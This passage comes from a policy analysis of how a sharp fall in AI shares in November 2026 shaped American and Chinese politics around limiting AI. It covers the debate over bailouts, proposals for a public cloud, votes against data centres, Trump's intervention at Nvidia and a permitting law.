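Funke and colleagues excluded stock-market crashes that did not become banking crises, so their findings on elections apply to Ramzanali's economy-wide crash but not to a sectoral burst. Mian and colleagues examined market crashes in the United States and found a negligible increase in the number of voters at the ideological extremes. A sectoral burst might therefore leave the American government as able to ratify an agreement as before, but it would also be less likely to produce the public anger that Remmelt expects.

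Neither study helps much with China. All 20 countries in Funke and colleagues' sample are advanced economies, and their results depend on competitive elections, which China does not have. A shared bust could weaken the American government while leaving Chinese leaders as secure as before. Beijing would then have more reason to doubt Washington's promises than the reverse.

Most of these studies measure economic reform, election results or opinions about the climate. The IMF database, which gives countries credit for adopting the Basel standards, comes closest to measuring an international limit. None of the studies covers a limit on a technology whose investors caused the crisis.

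## Government and reformer responses to a falling AI market, 2025 and 2026

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, and for about three weeks American officials had to respond to what looked like the start of a bust. It was the most direct test yet of how a falling AI market affects the politics of limiting AI. By then the White House had said what it would do if an AI company failed, and reformers had published plans for what to do in a crash.

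### The dispute over a government backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in an interview that she hoped the federal government might provide a "backstop" by guaranteeing some of the borrowing for chips and data centres. Under such a guarantee, the government repays the loan if the borrower can't. If lenders see a 10% chance each year that a $10 billion loan will fail and lose half its value, they expect to lose $500 million a year and charge at least that much extra in interest. With a full guarantee they could drop the extra charge, because taxpayers would bear the expected loss.

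The remark caused an immediate row. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Friar withdrew the suggestion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

The idea didn't disappear, however. Ramzanali cites a JPMorgan analysis of how the industry could raise $5 trillion over five years. The bank's analysts thought investors and lenders would probably provide all but $1.4 trillion, and they expected governments or other unusual sources to fill the gap. President Trump had also signed an order encouraging federal agencies to support data centres with loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. The White House was therefore offering to help AI companies build, although it was refusing to save one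 that was failing.

### Plans for a crash

Ramzanali wants Congress to refuse a bailout and proposes eight policies for it to debate before a crash:

- restrict circular financing, hidden debt, and state and local subsidies for data centres;
- prosecute any fraud that contributed to the crash;
- buy abandoned data centres and turn them into a public cloud;
- pay for AI research that serves the public and that companies may stop funding;
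- expand unemployment insurance and other protections for workers;
- separate the companies that develop AI from those that own data centres;
- regulate the largest digital companies like utilities, under a new agency;
- ban business models that depend on surveillance, such as targeted advertising.

All eight are domestic policies, and none is an international limit. Some of them would still affect the chances of one.

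The public cloud is the most important of these. Ramzanali expects some neoclouds to go bankrupt in a crash, along with some of the separate legal entities that own data centres. Courts might auction their buildings and chips, and national laboratories or state computing centres could buy them cheaply and offer computing time to researchers. A federal pilot scheme, the National AI Research Resource, already offers researchers time on a mixture of public and commercial computers. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to bid up the price of assets that nobody else wants.

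Such purchases would keep idle chips in use, even where a private owner would switch them off. At the $0.40 per chip-hour used in the earlier example, 100,000 chips cost about $350 million a year to run. A private owner needs at least that much in rent, but a government could let scientists use the chips for free. A bust would then remove less compute from the world, and the laboratories and universities that used the public cloud would support keeping it running.

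Public ownership of the chips would make a training cap easier to enforce, because officials would know where the chips were and could decide which jobs ran on them. Weather forecasters and medical researchers also have little need for enormous training runs. If a treaty later required inspections, inspectors could deal with one public agency instead of tracing buyers through the bankruptcy courts.

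Separating AI developers from data-centre owners could change who resists a limit. Google now trains leading models and owns the data centres that run them. If Congress split it in two, the developer might accept a training cap that the data-centre company opposed. Governments could then overrule the divided industry more easily, as they did with tin.

Other reformers have concentrated on preventing a rescue. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands from the technology companies. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to rescue AI companies if they fail. Barack Obama won a large victory in 2008, they write, but voters came to believe that his administration had rescued the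 bankers and left everyone else to cope alone.

Opposing a rescue can conflict with limiting AI, because a government that refuses to help companies can't attach conditions to its help, such as a promise to accept a training cap. If the government still provides relief, Ramzanali argues that the public should get something in return, such as shares in the companies, although these would also give the government a financial interest in their growth.

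In Kingdon's terms, these proposals are waiting for a policy window. A legislator looking for ideas right after a crash would find several domestic policies written for that situation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement is also ready, but it addresses superintelligence, a concern that a financial crash would not make more urgent.

### Votes for limits during the boom

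Voters turned against data centres before the worst of the fall in shares. Mollman (2026) reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that data centres featured in 41 ballot measures across ten states on 3 November. Voters supported some form of restriction or ban in all but one. In Texas, which has 27% of the country's planned data-centre capacity by one bank's estimate, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising an immediate moratorium on new approvals.

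Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks for developers, not about AI itself. Ballot measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised, so the 41 votes may overstate opposition in the country as a whole.

Newsweek found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. Legislators may conclude that defending the industry puts their seats at risk, which would lower L. But Republicans were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and Democrats did well everywhere, so many of the defeated members might have lost anyway.

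Politicians had been responding to this opposition for months. By September, the House had voted by a wide margin for a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Trump said in August that places rejecting data centres risked becoming "backwards and poor". By October he was suggesting that companies pay local people a "dividend".

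Nvidia's shares peaked only on 6 October, so a falling market can't explain the House vote or the start of the campaign against data centres. It also can't have contributed much to ballot measures that campaigners had prepared long before.

### The fall in November

If anything, the votes contributed to the fall. On 5 November, two days after the election, investors sold AI shares heavily, partly because they feared new limits would slow construction. The table combines figures from Mollman and Bomey with 23 November figures from Chittum (2026), *A selloff, a POTUS, or a recession*, and Condon (2026), *Nvidia's comeback bet*.

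| Date | Main news | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Investors react to the elections | −4.4% | −5.5% | about −9% |
| 6 November | Partial recovery | +0.3% | +1.1% | about +3% |
| 20 November | Anthropic's new shares fall | −3.7% | −5.3% | −14% |
| 23 November | Nvidia's chief executive returns | +4.7% | +6.5% | +31.5% |

By the close on 20 November, the S&P 500 was in a correction, a fall of more than 10% from its recent high. The Nasdaq had lost 10% in a week, its worst since the pandemic began in March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026).

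The elections were only one cause. In September the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. Investors also doubted that companies could keep spending so much, legislators from both parties wanted stricter controls on chip exports, and then Nvidia lost its chief executive.

None of these causes gave officials a new reason to think AI was weak or harmless, so the fall is a poor test of the prediction that a bust would make people stop worrying about AI. A crash after a long period without technical progress might affect B quite differently.

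### Trump and Nvidia

Trump first responded by defending the industry. He blamed the market's fall on the Democrats' success, and on 6 November he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". He promised to work with any state that wanted to get rich from data centres.

American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a neocloud, for smuggling chips. Many of Nvidia's deals with suppliers depended on a personal understanding with Jensen Huang, its co-founder, and had no written contract.

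Nvidia's board at first refused to take Jensen Huang back. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) describes how Trump then pressed for his return, with help from Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who a week earlier had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at the company. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a report that the president dialled into a board meeting himself. The board voted unanimously on Sunday 22 November to reinstate Huang and announced the decision the next morning.

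This was a rescue only in a loose sense, because Nvidia was in no danger of failing. It had just reported excellent results and raised its forecast for 2027. Trump was trying to protect share prices and to keep Huang, whom he considered essential. He was afraid that a Chinese company would hire him. When an interviewer asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, Trump answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*).

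In 2025 Sacks argued that the country did not need to save any particular AI company, but a year later the White House treated a single executive as irreplaceable. By then the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6% since early October, a painful drop but far from a crash. If that drop was enough to involve the president, the vice president and two cabinet members in a company's choice of chief executive, they would probably do much more in a bust.

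Trump, the industry's most powerful defender, became more active as prices fell, whereas the optimists expect falling prices to leave the industry with fewer defenders. He has long treated the stock market as a measure of his success. Some economists also feared that further losses would slow growth, because rising shares had encouraged households to spend. The fall therefore seems to have raised L for him, and his fear of losing Huang to China suggests that it raised C too. In the invented example, the government refused a limit during the boom because 60 was less than 80. If C and L each rose by 5, the 80 would become 90.

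Trump also had a stake in Nvidia worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside firms manage his investments by automatically copying market indexes, and that neither he nor his family has any influence over them. His concern for the wider market alone would explain what he did.

The episode could also lower other governments' trust in American enforcement. Nvidia's board asked whether Huang was a security risk, and the administration assured it that he was not. The assurance may well be correct, but Chinese negotiators might wonder whether Washington would also be lenient towards a chip company suspected of breaking a treaty if punishing it would upset the market. That doubt would lower Beijing's q.

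Huang's return may make a later bust larger. The interim chief executive had shown some willingness to reconsider the deals through which Nvidia finances its own customers. Condon quotes an analyst who expects "more of the same" now that Huang is back, although Nvidia has warned that it may not need all the computing capacity it has promised to buy. Investors may also conclude that the White House will step in whenever AI shares fall far enough, and so take more risks. *It's still Trump's stock market* (Peck, 2026) describes the reinstatement as the latest of the administration's moves to support share prices.

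### The permitting law

In the same weeks, Congress passed a law that makes data centres easier to power. The Senate approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later. The law speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews, and makes it harder for a president to cancel permits (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Few of its provisions mention data centres, but a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to opening them.

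In *Comments from the Editors*, Raskin (2026) and Kristina Karlsson call the bill a "regulatory AI bailout" and expect a financial one to follow. They compare the bill with two laws, passed in 1980 and 1982, that loosened the rules for American savings banks to help them survive. Many of the banks took greater risks and failed anyway, and the rescue cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) see both the bill and the Nvidia intervention as attempts to protect AI from economic reality.

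Supporters say that the law makes data centres pay their share. Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that federal regulators will have to charge large data centres for their electricity and the grid improvements they need. According to the office of Martin Heinrich, one of the two Democratic senators who introduced the bill, data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over the next decade, $35 billion more than under earlier policy. Supporters also argue that wind and solar power would benefit most, because they depend on new long-distance lines that are hard to get approved.

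The extra $35 billion comes to $3.5 billion a year, less than half of 1% of the roughly $800 billion that the biggest technology companies have spent on data centres and equipment in 2026. The charge will protect some households from higher bills, but it is too small to discourage much building. Faster access to power is probably worth far more to the companies than the charge.

Calling the permitting law a "bailout" is misleading about its origins, because four senators introduced the bill in September, before Nvidia's shares peaked, and Congress had failed for decades to agree on something similar. The comparison with savings banks is also imperfect, because the law doesn't let struggling companies gamble with government-insured deposits. But it could worsen a glut by helping companies build faster when they may already be building too much.

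The falling market may have affected the law's timing more than its content. Supporters already had a reason to hurry, since a Democratic House was unlikely to pass such a bill in 2027. Only 46 House Democrats voted for it, although fifteen Democratic senators did, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. Labour unions and business groups both praised it, which shows that the construction boom has won supporters on both sides of American politics. The law was able to pass within a month of voters backing restrictions almost everywhere they had the chance.

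### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to regulate AI more strictly and slow the construction of data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who will lead the Senate banking committee, plans to investigate whether Nvidia complied with export controls. She also wants the administration to explain what it told Nvidia's board about Huang. The Securities and Exchange Commission is examining Nvidia's accounts, according to a report cited by Bomey.

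Legislators were questioning Huang even before the new members arrived. On 2 December Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% after members of Congress said his explanations had not convinced them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). A fund manager told Xinhua that investors had forgiven Huang but that "lawmakers and regulators have not".

Congress and the White House have therefore moved in opposite directions, which limits what either can do. Trump can veto a law that caps AI training, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. He also leads negotiations with other countries, so a Democratic Congress could not reach an agreement with China on its own.

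The scrutiny is also mostly about chips reaching China. It might lead Congress to require better chip tracking, which an international limit would need. But it could just as easily lead to tighter American export controls, which would give Beijing another grievance without restricting AI training by American companies.

Congress may also have little say in a financial rescue. In an October essay for The Atlantic, Raskin, a former Federal Reserve governor, argued that the government's emergency powers had grown with every crisis since 2008. Raskin called the president's authority over such rescues practically limitless and argued that Trump could use these powers to save favoured companies on any terms he liked. The main power comes from an old provision, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allows emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

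Since Dodd-Frank, the Federal Reserve has had to lend through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers. It can't openly design one to save a single company, though it might still be able to lend to any firm that owns AI chips. In 2008 the Treasury had to ask Congress for money, which gave legislators some influence over the terms. If Trump could fund a rescue without asking Congress, people who hope to make it conditional on accepting limits on AI would have to persuade him, and he opposes strong regulation.

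Under Trump, the US government has already acquired stakes in Intel, US Steel and Westinghouse, and arranged to receive 15% of Nvidia's revenue from selling certain older chips to China. If a new limit reduced those sales by $10 billion, the government would lose $1.5 billion. That is a trivial sum for the Treasury, but the government could find a large stake in a rescued AI company much harder to ignore.

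### Markets and investment in early December

AI shares had recovered only part of their losses by early December. Nvidia had fallen 47.5% from its October peak and needed a 90% rise to return to it, so its gain of 31.5% on 23 November still left it about 31% below the peak. On 1 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,800, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). That was slightly above its level on 6 November and about 4% below its level before the post-election fall.

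The recovery faltered on 4 December, when Nvidia led another fall in stocks. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% and finished below its level at the end of November (24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally*, 2026). Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again on 9 December.

Trump said on 1 December that he had prevented a "market collapse" by supporting Huang (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). The jump in prices on 23 November suggests that Huang's absence mattered to investors, or that they welcomed a sign of government protection, but it can't show what would have happened without him. Shares often bounce after a steep fall, and interest rates and opposition to data centres were unchanged after his return.

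Investment, meanwhile, had not fallen. Companies still planned to spend more in 2027, and Nvidia was reporting record demand. The industry could also still raise very large sums, so it was not yet in a bust. On 19 November, the day before that week's steepest losses, Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale in history. Its shares fell 8.5% the next day but closed at $88.91, still above the $83 that the first investors had paid.

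The November fall could still be the start of a bust, since British railway construction also kept growing for two years after shares peaked. But by early December AI companies still had money for lobbying, and there had been no large wave of failed projects and cancelled jobs, so the argument that a bust would make limits easier to reach remains untested. There is better evidence on how quickly a government will act to prevent a bust.

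### Talks with China

The fall in AI shares had no visible effect on international talks. The September agreement on an AI dialogue came before the market peaked. The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced no cap on AI, and Trump's statement that day against strong regulation was consistent with his position before the elections.

Three weeks gave diplomats little time to react, since governments usually settle most of a summit's results well in advance. The S&P 500 entered its correction only on the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and by the following Monday it was back within 10% of its high. Negotiators had little reason to think the American industry had become permanently weaker.

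Chinese AI shares had already fallen by 40%, and for a few weeks the AI market was falling in both China and the United States, which is when the two countries should find it easiest to agree on limits. Both governments instead tried to support share prices, Trump through Nvidia's board and Beijing through its state investors.
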